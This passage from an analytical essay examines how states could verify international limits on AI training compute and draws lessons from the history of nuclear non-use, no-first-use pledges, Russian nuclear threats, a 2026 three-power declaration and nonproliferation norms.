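The degree of human control may leave no physical trace. A foreign satellite can record a drone strike but not whether an officer approved the target. Even an inspector in the control room would see only a person, a screen and a button. Whether that person has enough time and information to refuse depends on orders, training and the pace of battle, all of which can change after the inspector leaves. For rules requiring human control, q may be close to zero unless an insider discloses a violation.

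### The state of compute verification

Researchers have focused mostly on the part of AI that outsiders can see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an agreement would ideally restrict dangerous development directly, but the science of AI safety is too immature for that, so the report uses limits on training compute as a proxy.

The most ambitious plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that employs Barnett and Scher and wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with seven other proposals. Four of the eight cap the total number of calculations in a training run, and the highest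 cap is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues' draft has the lowest cap and would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, far below the size at which anyone can reliably find a hidden site.

How would inspectors check the sites they do know about? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods that could each provide separate evidence:

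- Security features in the chips themselves would log what the chips do.
- Devices on the network would intercept the data that passes between chips.
- Sensors would measure power use and other physical signs, to check that the declared work accounts for all of the computing.
- Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors would interview staff.
- National intelligence agencies would look for violations on their own.

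Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in such a system. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attempt to defeat them, and the technical methods can probably be circumvented until research advances. The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, but it is unclear how well they would work.

Other hardware controls are no further along. Some proposals would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody could combine them into a large cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that chips with such limits built in do not yet exist and that replacing the current stock would take years. Companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, but the technique weakens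 the case for limiting connections between chips.

Interest in verification grew in the second half of 2026. IFP, an American think tank, recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. In November, the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They conclude that practical arrangements both countries could accept will need more research and testing. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident that independent auditors could check limits on developing and deploying frontier AI.

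Better instruments would not remove the political difficulty of verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union saw inspectors as possible spies. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. Daley expects the same tension over AI, because the access that reassures a rival can also expose secrets, and better analysis of the data would increase both the reassurance and the exposure.

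### Could controls on chips make intent irrelevant?

Mint's October 2026 opinion article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* makes a good case that governments may not need to rely on one another's intentions if they can trace compute. Training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and anyone who cheated would have to convince the world that they were doing something else. The supply chain is also narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and each takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to deliver. The article proposes that states stop making chips that can train frontier models and permit only chips that run approved ones.

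Koopmanschap and Barten agree that governments could track new chips from the factory, or halt production if tracking failed. Inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only at the start of an agreement, because nobody could hide new ones. So the objection is largely right for the very largest training runs, where detection could be good enough to deter cheating even if no official believed in the rule.

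This advantage may not last. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three, when it would be too small for satellites to find reliably. At the fastest rate, this would happen within a year. Governments could slow the decline by restricting research, but research is also hard to monitor.

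Another weakness of verification is that it depends on states' consent. Barnett expects that states may refuse to open military data centres, and that some may stockpile chips before an agreement begins. Even a state that complied would then struggle to prove it.

The most important limitation of chip controls is that they target training. A state whose chips can only run approved models can still decide what to do with those models, including whether an officer approves their targets. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors from their analysis, and a small military system might well run on those.

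### Unseen violators

The opposite objection is that norms need detection as much as treaties do, since nobody can shame a violator for a violation that goes undetected. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) claims that AI arms control will fail without a way to verify commitments.

The objection is correct about most of the ways norms work. Damage to reputation and criticism at home are both part of L in the game, so they have no effect when q is zero. The claim that norms matter most for hidden conduct is therefore true only of norms that officials have internalised or that the armed forces have built into their training. A declaration that a government signed to please others gives it almost no reason to comply in secret.

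Violations that continue for longer are more likely to be detected, which helps deterrence a little. If q is 0.1 a year, a violation that continues for seven years has a slightly better than even chance of being detected. But the formula already allows for this, and many leaders do not look seven years ahead. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss from the norm's collapse is only 2 in today's terms instead of 18. Detection would then have to be certain to deter even the smaller temptation, where B is 2.

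A norm can also improve detection, because violations hidden from foreigners are usually known to insiders, such as the engineers who change the software, the lawyers who review it and the officers who receive new orders. Suppose each insider has one chance in a thousand of reporting a breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 1 per cent with 10 insiders, nearly 10 per cent with 100, and 63 per cent with 1,000. People who think the rule is right are more likely to report a breach, so internalisation raises q as well as c.

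Scher suggests that governments encourage whistleblowing by copying an American programme that gives people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. He also expects that criminalising certain AI research, and the resulting stigma, could cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. He calls this estimate speculative, and it concerns researchers' behaviour more than governments'.

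Insiders cannot be relied on to expose violations. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know and how loyal they are. The Soviet Union employed thousands of people on a secret biological weapons programme despite having joined the treaty that banned it. Automation may make whistleblowing even less dependable, because if AI systems come to do most of the research, fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing. A small team changing a weapon's settings is also less likely to include someone who objects than an army retraining all its drone crews.

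### When a lead makes punishment empty

Detection deters a state from violating a norm only if other states can still punish it effectively. Daley raises the possibility that a large enough lead in frontier AI would give whoever held it a lasting and decisive advantage. A state that expected to gain such a lead would have little reason to accept monitoring, since early warning would help its rivals catch up. He concludes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

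To include this case in the game, let w be the chance that, by the time the rival detects a violation, the violator is so far ahead that retaliation no longer harms it. The expected loss per period then falls from L to (1 − w)L. In the easier example, where B is 2 and the required detection probability was 0.11, q must be at least 0.22 if w is 0.5. If w is 0.9, q would have to be at least 1.11, which is impossible. When w reaches 1, even perfect detection has no deterrent effect, and again only c can secure compliance.

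Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem. They try to detect a theft before a state can finish a weapon, and they can set deadlines for doing so because they know roughly how long the remaining steps take. There is no agreed estimate of how long a secret lead in AI would take to become decisive, or whether any lead would. That uncertainty may help make limited monitoring possible. Daley thinks such monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last, because each then has some reason to want warning of what the other is doing.

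A government that did believe a violation would give it a decisive lead would be most tempted to break the norm just when punishment mattered least. Conscience might not restrain its leaders much either, if they put their duty to protect the country first. Taking officers out of drone strikes is unlikely to bring such a lead, so the problem chiefly concerns the training of advanced AI. Inspectors have a better chance of detecting a violation there, but they might have to do so before the training run is finished.

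## The norm against using nuclear weapons

If a government expects no effective punishment for breaking a rule, only its own reluctance can stop it. The United States was nearly in this position when it fought in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf against opponents that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it used none in any of these wars. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Scholars disagree about how much of this restraint comes from a norm.

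### Four explanations

The best-known explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons is deterrence. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) accepts that fear of retaliation explains why the superpowers did not attack each other after the late 1950s, when American territory became vulnerable to Soviet weapons. Realists, who explain world politics by power and material interests, doubt that norms add anything to the explanation. Tannenwald's 2005 article describes their view that any tradition of non-use would simply reflect the interests of the strongest states.

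A second explanation is that nuclear weapons are rarely useful on a battlefield. There may be few targets large enough to justify them, too few bombs to spare, or no trained crews to deliver them. Leaders may also fear long-term consequences, such as other states deciding they need nuclear weapons too.

Paul's tradition of non-use, which rests on concern for reputation, is a third explanation, and Tannenwald's taboo is a fourth. She thinks the overall pattern of restraint makes no sense without the taboo, though she does not claim that it explains every case or even most of the restraint. The taboo forbids first use and also changes how people classify weapons, so that they count nuclear bombs, but not ordinary ones, as "weapons of mass destruction". As an unintended result, conventional bombing may escape criticism because it is not nuclear.

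Tannenwald looks for the taboo in records of what officials said to one another. If only material factors mattered, officials would discuss targets, stockpiles and escalation. If a taboo mattered, some would treat public revulsion as a reason not to use the bomb, and others would say that using it was simply wrong. But Paul would also expect officials to worry about public revulsion, so only remarks that using the bomb was wrong favour a taboo over a tradition.

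### Why opponents without nuclear weapons are the test

When both sides have nuclear weapons, a state may hold back because it fears retaliation or because it believes using them is wrong, so its restraint is little evidence of either motive. Fear of nuclear retaliation should disappear when the opponent has no nuclear weapons. If a state still holds back, it must have another reason.

Besides the three American wars, Tannenwald points to Britain, which did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and to the Soviet Union, which accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. She also notes that states without nuclear weapons have attacked states that had them. China did so in Korea, and Iraq fired on Israel and American forces in 1991 even though Israel and the United States had some 20,000 warheads between them. She suggests that the attackers may have counted on the norm. They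 may instead have judged that the stakes were too low for a nuclear response, and it is hard to tell which without records of their deliberations.

Tannenwald's baseline is 1945, when there was no taboo. Most officials who knew about the bomb assumed the United States would use it as soon as it was ready. Years of firebombing had accustomed them to the destruction of cities, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive. The few doubters had to make the case against using it. Tannenwald measures the growth of the norm by how far this burden of proof later shifted to those who wanted to use the bomb.

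### Korea

The burden had begun to shift within five years. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and in late November Chinese troops entered the war and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but could do little to threaten the United States. President Truman's advisers discussed using atomic weapons on and off for a year before ruling them out.

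The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, gave mostly military reasons against using the bomb in Korea. They thought the stockpile was too small to use in Asia when Europe might need it, that Korea offered few useful targets, and that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. The State Department worried more about world opinion. One of its officials warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", even if its military results were no different from conventional bombing. When Truman let slip to reporters that he was considering the bomb, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Officials from poorer countries complained that Americans were willing to use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

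The military reasons may not have been independent of the norm. Tannenwald observes that officers who wanted to use the bomb generally found suitable targets in Korea, while those who opposed it found none. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University told the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, that there were many large targets but that his forces had not trained to hit them. Tannenwald thinks Truman's distaste for the bomb had slowed the preparations. That is plausible, but it needs direct evidence, because otherwise any practical obstacle could count as evidence for the taboo.

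Recollections can also be unreliable. Dean Rusk, a senior diplomat at the time, later said that Truman "never spent an instant" thinking about all-out war on Chinese cities. But records show that Truman's administration repeatedly discussed atomic weapons, and in April 1951 it authorised the new commander, Matthew Ridgway, to use them if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

The records from 1953 are stronger evidence, because they are of private discussions among people who disliked the norm and had no reason to invent it. President Eisenhower took office that January, determined to end the stalemated war in Korea. The US stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, and smaller weapons for battlefield use were now available. His National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons on seven occasions that spring. Eisenhower said that the "tabu" on atomic weapons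 "would have to be destroyed". His secretary of state, Dulles, agreed but admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb".

Despite the norm, in May 1953 the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China that included atomic weapons, in case the peace talks collapsed. A general explained that American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and then bomb them. This weakens Schelling's contrast between Eisenhower's attitudes to nuclear weapons and to gas, since by 1953 Eisenhower's administration had made plans for using both. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented a casual decision and delayed the choice.

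Truman and Dulles represent different kinds of restraint. Truman seems to have felt horror at the bomb, which corresponds to c, the internal cost in the game. Dulles felt little or none, and held back because of how others would react. Nobody can hide a nuclear attack, so that reaction was certain, which means q was 1 in the game. Of the two, only Truman's kind of restraint might stop a government from secretly breaking a rule on AI.

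### Vietnam

In Vietnam, the United States accepted defeat by a small country that had no nuclear weapons. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson gave nuclear options little serious thought. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger explored them further and made vague threats, but they did not come close to using nuclear weapons either.

A lack of targets does not explain this well. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson on national security, later observed that fairly small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. But the military case for using them was not clear-cut. In a secret 1967 study, four scientists, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, found that battlefield nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other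 side obtained such weapons and retaliated with them.

Escalation was a more serious worry. American leaders feared that invading North Vietnam or using nuclear weapons there would bring China into the war, and that they might then need nuclear weapons to win it. The Joint Chiefs thought this risk was lower than civilian leaders did, and estimated that nuclear weapons would be more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese attack. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, later said that their "cavalier" advice had appalled him. The Soviet Union had a large arsenal and China tested its first bomb in 1964, but Bundy recalled that fear of nuclear retaliation from either influenced the decision "very little, if at all".

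Tannenwald argues that political and moral objections carried more weight during the Vietnam War because US officials could not agree on the military risks of using nuclear weapons. Officials expected the world to condemn the United States if it used them, especially against Asians again. She makes a good case that the norm contributed to US restraint, but Vietnam is an imperfect test because fear of a wider war would have been a reason for caution even without the norm.

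### The Gulf War

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and no nuclear-armed ally was likely to fight for it, so fear of retaliation explains less about why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons there than in Korea or Vietnam. Tannenwald argues that by then officials took the special status of nuclear weapons for granted. The phrase "only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons" circulated in wartime criticism of the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein.

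The behaviour of American leaders largely fits this account. Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his memoirs that he had his staff study the nuclear options. They found that seriously damaging one armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Powell showed the result to the secretary of defence and then had the study destroyed. Before the fighting began, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq, in deliberately vague terms, that it would suffer severe consequences if it used chemical weapons. He later revealed that President George H. W. Bush had already decided not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons.

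Bush's decision is evidence of restraint that did not depend on fear of nuclear retaliation. But he gave up little by not using nuclear weapons, because the United States and its allies were far stronger than Iraq and drove it out of Kuwait with conventional forces. Powell's study also suggests that the weapons would have worked badly. For both reasons, B in the game was small.

None of the three wars gave the United States both a strong temptation to use nuclear weapons and an opponent that posed no risk of escalation, and none threatened its survival. No nuclear-armed state has yet accepted destruction by an invader rather than use its weapons, so the record provides no evidence of whether the norm would hold in that situation.

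### What the public would accept

Since about 2010, many researchers have turned from archives to survey experiments. They present participants with a fictional crisis and randomly vary one detail between groups, so they can attribute differences in the groups' answers to that detail.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans about an attack on a secret al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory. Support for using nuclear weapons rose dramatically when the scenario made them more likely than conventional weapons to destroy the target. Opponents seemed to fear mainly that a nuclear strike would set a precedent for nuclear attacks on the United States or its allies. Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few of the features of a taboo.

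In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test, modelled on the choice Truman faced in 1945. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can continue the ground war and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Close to 60 per cent of the Americans surveyed approved of the bombing, even when they read that it would kill two million civilians.

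People in other countries share these attitudes. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that majorities endorsed nuclear use when it was the most effective option. Support fell when the attack would kill many civilians, which suggests a general concern for civilians more than a special prohibition on nuclear weapons.

Another series of experiments tested whether people judge foreign governments more strictly than their own. American planners once expected them to. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC 68, an influential policy paper from 1950, which predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but that more people abroad would doubt its justice. Schwartz gave people in the United States and India scenarios such as a war with Iran and varied which country used nuclear weapons. He reports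 in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack than when the respondents' own country did. Between 37 and 54 per cent approved when the attacker was foreign.

These results challenge Paul's argument as much as Tannenwald's. If people in friendly countries would tolerate a nuclear attack, the damage to the attacker's reputation might be smaller than leaders have assumed. However, none of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, and the surveys asked only about attacks by friendly countries. People in the rest of the world might be much less forgiving.

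### From the public to its leaders

These answers may not show what a president would do. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. Respondents do not have to give the order or live with the consequences. Their opinions may also change. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account of Sagan and Valentino's work by the Stanford research centre CISAC, reports that Americans' attitudes can shift with the arguments they meet in press reports. A real crisis would produce many such arguments, including warnings from generals and foreign governments.

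Leaders have sometimes been more cautious than the public. In 1945, 80 per cent of Americans surveyed approved of the atomic bombings, but Truman was reluctant to repeat them five years later. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of Cold War games in which American officials and officers acted out crises, and found that the players were generally unwilling to use nuclear weapons. Like surveys, games have no real stakes, but the players knew far more about the weapons than survey respondents did and were closer to the people who would decide whether to use them.

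The surveys do undermine one way the norm might work, which is through leaders' fear of public outrage. That fear was part of why Dulles and Eisenhower held back. In 1958 Eisenhower estimated that half of American opinion and as much as two-thirds of the world opposed his policy of relying on nuclear weapons. A president today who read the surveys might expect less resistance at home. The surveys are therefore better evidence that the public would not reliably stop a determined leader than that leaders want to use the weapons. If so, restraint depends heavily on what officials themselves believe, and the surveys provide very little evidence about that.

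### No-first-use pledges

The norm is against using nuclear weapons first, and a government can make it declared policy by promising never to do so. China made this promise after its first test in 1964, and India did after its 1998 tests. Most other nuclear-armed states refuse to make it. NATO rejected a German proposal for a no-first-use policy in 1999. During the Cold War, it had expected to need nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion, because the Soviet Union and its allies had more conventional forces.

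A no-first-use pledge is hard to verify because a missile kept for retaliation looks the same as one kept for a first strike. The pledge therefore depends on the state's intent, much like a promise to keep an officer in charge of drone strikes. The Soviet Union pledged no first use in 1982, but leaked military documents later showed that its forces had plans for a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces were weak.

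Outsiders can still look for signs of sincerity in how a state organises its forces. China centralised control so that nobody could use its nuclear weapons without an order from the top leadership, and in its combat regulations of 1975 it told the army that China would never use them first. Its leaders debated for years whether to allow exceptions, for instance in a war over Taiwan, and decided not to. Instructions to a state's own army are more persuasive than a speech at the United Nations. But many observers doubt that China would keep the pledge if its nuclear forces were attacked with conventional weapons. In 2024 the American government said that the policy had already been ambiguous before China's recent build-up.

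India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is also somewhat uncertain. India's defence minister said in 2019 that the policy might change depending on the circumstances, although an Indian diplomat reaffirmed it at the UN in September 2025.

### Russian threats since 2022

Russia put more pressure on the norm when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, President Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto higher alert. In September, after a series of Russian defeats, he said that he would use every available means to defend Russian territory and that he was not bluffing. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons because it gave up those it inherited from the Soviet Union.

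Other governments responded by restating the norm. In November 2022, G20 leaders meeting in Bali declared that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Russia, a G20 member, accepted the text. China and India, whose trade Russia badly needed, accepted it too, which probably made it harder for Putin to dismiss the statement as Western pressure. Because the declaration covers threats as well as use, Russia had already broken the rule by that standard.

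Two years later Russia loosened its conditions for using nuclear weapons. Its earlier doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state. The doctrine that Putin signed on 19 November 2024 requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear state as a joint attack, which describes Ukraine and its Western suppliers. The doctrine still presents nuclear use as a response to aggression rather than an ordinary way to fight, so Russia widened the exceptions to the norm but did not reject it.

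Despite these threats, Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. It held back when its troops retreated in 2022, when Ukrainian forces entered Russian territory in 2024, and when it lost the use of a key bridge to Crimea shortly before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026. A norm is one possible reason for this restraint. Other possible reasons are that the United States had warned of catastrophic consequences, that Russia's trading partners objected, and that a small nuclear weapon might have achieved little against dispersed troops. Without records of what Putin and his advisers said in private, nobody can separate these reasons as Tannenwald did for Korea.

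The threats may have succeeded in another way, since Western governments were slow to supply some weapons partly for fear of escalation. If other states conclude that nuclear threats work, the expectation that states won't make them could weaken, even though nobody has carried one out.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, two years to the day after Putin signed the new doctrine, he met Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, China. It was the first summit of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. The official text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern UN reform, fuel supplies, and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

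The fourth point, which is two sentences long, is about nuclear weapons. In it, the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The White House published its own version as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the governments' versions differ mainly in the order in which they list the countries and leaders.

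Ozimek traces the sentence on nuclear war to President Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and to the joint statement that he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, issued in Geneva the following year. The leaders of the five nuclear states recognised by the NPT, including Putin, repeated the sentence in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine and raised its nuclear alert.

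The sentence expresses a judgement about nuclear war but contains no promise to refrain from first use, from threats or from building more weapons. A government could endorse it and still plan a single small strike, on the theory that one strike is not a nuclear war. The G20's 2022 wording was stricter because it ruled out both use and threats. Nothing in the Shenzhen text suggests that the leaders meant to create a legal obligation, and the text has no provision for checking compliance.

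The promised dialogue is more concrete, but it has no date. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders announced no arms control talks. Trump has long wanted such talks, and China has long refused them because its arsenal is much smaller. The Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. Putin acknowledged that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball, director of the US-based Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric".

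The declaration could still help the norm a little, because other governments can quote it if Russia makes new threats. But it also says that the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, should not abuse its jurisdiction. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found this "pushback against international norms and courts" the most interesting part. The declaration doesn't mention AI or who may order a launch, although Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would stay in contact, so outsiders can start by checking whether the nuclear dialogue takes place.

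## The norms against acquiring and testing nuclear weapons

The norm against using nuclear weapons mainly restrains the nine governments that have them, while a norm against acquiring them has to restrain all other governments, including those that could build a bomb if they wanted one. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cites an estimate that about thirty countries then had the industry and expertise to build one in a crash programme. Since then, only three more countries have tested weapons: India and Pakistan, which were already close, in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

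### The NPT bargain

The NPT allows only the five states that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 to keep them. According to *Is the NPT unraveling?*, a study of speeches at the treaty's review conferences, few people at the time expected the other members to go without the bomb forever while five states kept theirs. The negotiators therefore paired the ban on new nuclear states with a promise that the existing ones would disarm and an offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many governments still thought the deal was unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", as the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* recounts.

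The reactors and trained engineers that come with the offer of peaceful technology also bring a state closer to a bomb. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests require it, but only North Korea has left. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea is nearly an exception, since it worked towards a bomb as a member and tested one less than four years after announcing its withdrawal.

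Selection may explain this record. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty because they wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, so its members may simply be the states that didn't want one.

### Security, politics and prestige

Sagan compares three explanations of why states build nuclear weapons or give them up. In the first, which he calls the security model, a state builds the bomb because a rival has it, and the new bomb then threatens another state. The Soviet Union responded to the United States, China to both, India to China and Pakistan to India. States without such a threat, or with a nuclear-armed ally, can do without the bomb. In this model the NPT is useful mainly because it reassures each member that its neighbours aren't building the bomb either.

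Sagan objects that researchers often start from a decision and work backwards to a threat they assume caused it. His main example is India. China tested its first bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. American intelligence had estimated in 1963 that India could test within four or five years, but India did not test until 1974 and began no emergency programme in the meantime. Instead, politicians and scientists argued. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission lobbied for one, and the next head of the commission stopped the preparations.

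Indira Gandhi finally approved a test in 1974 on the advice of a few aides and nuclear scientists. Her defence minister learned of the final decision about ten days before the explosion, and her foreign minister 48 hours before. Her government was unpopular, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan concedes that this does not prove her motive, but it fits his domestic politics model better than the idea that the test was a careful response to China.

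Sagan's third explanation, the norms model, treats nuclear weapons as symbols. Poor countries run national airlines at a loss because their leaders think a modern state should have one, and some leaders may have wanted the bomb for a similar reason. What the bomb symbolises can change, so a state that would once have gained great-power status by acquiring it may later become an outcast for doing so. Sagan thinks this change depends on power as well as persuasion. The most powerful states promoted the NPT because it suited them, though he argues that its norms later constrained them too.

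In *Nonproliferation Norms*, Rublee distinguishes three ways a norm can lead a government to forgo nuclear weapons. Persuasion changes what the government wants. Under social conformity, the government still wants the weapons but wants the approval of others more. Under identification, it follows the example of a state it admires. Of the three, persuasion gives a government the most reason to forgo a secret programme.

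### Japan, Sweden, South Africa and Ukraine

Eisaku Satō, Japan's prime minister in the late 1960s, privately favoured nuclear weapons, but in 1967 he announced that Japan would not possess them, make them or allow them on its territory. A secret study for his government, leaked in 1994, concluded that American protection was enough to deter an attack. It also warned that Japan's dense population would make it very vulnerable in a nuclear war, and that a weapons programme would isolate the country. Satō had another reason to forgo nuclear weapons: he wanted the United States to return the island of Okinawa, and Japan's entry into the NPT was part of that deal.

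Most of the Japanese public opposed nuclear weapons outright. In Rublee's terms, the public seems to have been persuaded by the norm, while Satō seems to have conformed to it. The norm probably made a bomb less attractive to him, but the study suggests he would have found it much harder to do without one if Japan had had no ally.

Sweden, one of Rublee's five cases, had no formal ally. Its defence researchers had studied nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and in the 1950s many officers and politicians wanted to build them. The governing Social Democrats were divided and postponed the decision for years, and Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. Sweden is a better case than Japan for studying the influence of a norm, but other factors could also explain its decision. A bomb would have taken money from conventional forces, and secret military cooperation with Western countries gave Sweden some hope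 of help in a war.

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had needed a deterrent because of Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops who arrived in Angola from 1975, and that this need ended with the Cold War. The dates don't fit this account very well. The minister of mines authorised research on nuclear explosives in 1971, apparently for mining, and the prime minister approved the first devices in 1974, before the Cubans came. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the weapons in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government later burned the programme's records. Sagan infers that it feared leaving the bomb to the African National Congress, which was likely to take power.

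Long and Grillot (2000) respond that a theory of pure self-interest would have predicted that South Africa and Ukraine would keep their weapons, so any explanation has to include leaders' beliefs. Ogilvie-White (1998), in *Theorising Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argues that both states valued nuclear capability more for bargaining than for war. South Africa's plan supports her argument. If Soviet-backed forces attacked, the government intended to reveal its arsenal, and perhaps test a weapon, to shock the United States into intervening. The norm therefore played a fairly small part in South Africa's case, although joining the NPT helped the country end its isolation.

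Sagan applies his norms model to Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons when it became independent in 1991 and sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Ukraine needed recognition and aid, and keeping the weapons would have put it at odds with nearly everyone who could provide either. But Moscow still controlled the launch systems, and Ukraine received reactor fuel and written security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Many Ukrainians also found it hard to imagine Russia as an enemy.

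*Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation* re-examines Sagan's cases and concludes that norms and domestic politics matter but are themselves shaped by security. This is a fair criticism of crediting the norm alone, but it doesn't make the norm redundant, because Ukraine's need for Western approval could influence its decision only if Western governments disapproved of new nuclear states.

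### Alliances, supplies, sanctions and force

An alliance's contribution can be judged partly by what happens when allies begin to doubt it. The European Leadership Network's *How opposing views on nuclear deterrence fracture the non proliferation regime* reports that doubts about American protection are feeding debates on nuclear weapons in South Korea and Japan, and talk of a European deterrent. In December 2025 an unnamed official in the Japanese prime minister's office suggested that Japan should consider acquiring nuclear weapons. The government quickly said that its policy had not changed. Such talk is far from a weapons programme, but it followed a change in the alliance rather than in the norm.

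Supply controls matter most for states that lack the industry to build nuclear weapons. They cannot explain why the thirty or so countries that could build them did not, so Sagan wanted policymakers to pay more attention to the demand for nuclear weapons.

The best-known trial of sanctions came in 1998, after India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May. American law required the president to cut off most aid and oppose loans from the World Bank, and Japan froze its own new aid. Pakistan saw these penalties and still tested on 28 May, because its leaders thought they had to match India. Within months Congress allowed the president to waive many of the penalties. The United States lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted both countries' help after the attacks on New York and Washington. Neither country gave up its weapons. North Korea tested five more times after the UN first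 imposed sanctions on it in 2006.

These failures make sanctions look weaker than they are. Governments impose sanctions mainly on the states most determined to go ahead, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. India and Pakistan were also hard to deter because each feared a nuclear-armed neighbour more than a loss of aid. Sanctions should work better against a country like Japan, which depends on trade and imported fuel, though no one has needed to impose them.

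Military force can directly reduce a government's ability to build nuclear weapons. It can destroy a plant even if the government has no respect for the norm, but the government may want a bomb more afterwards.

### An estimate of the treaty's effect

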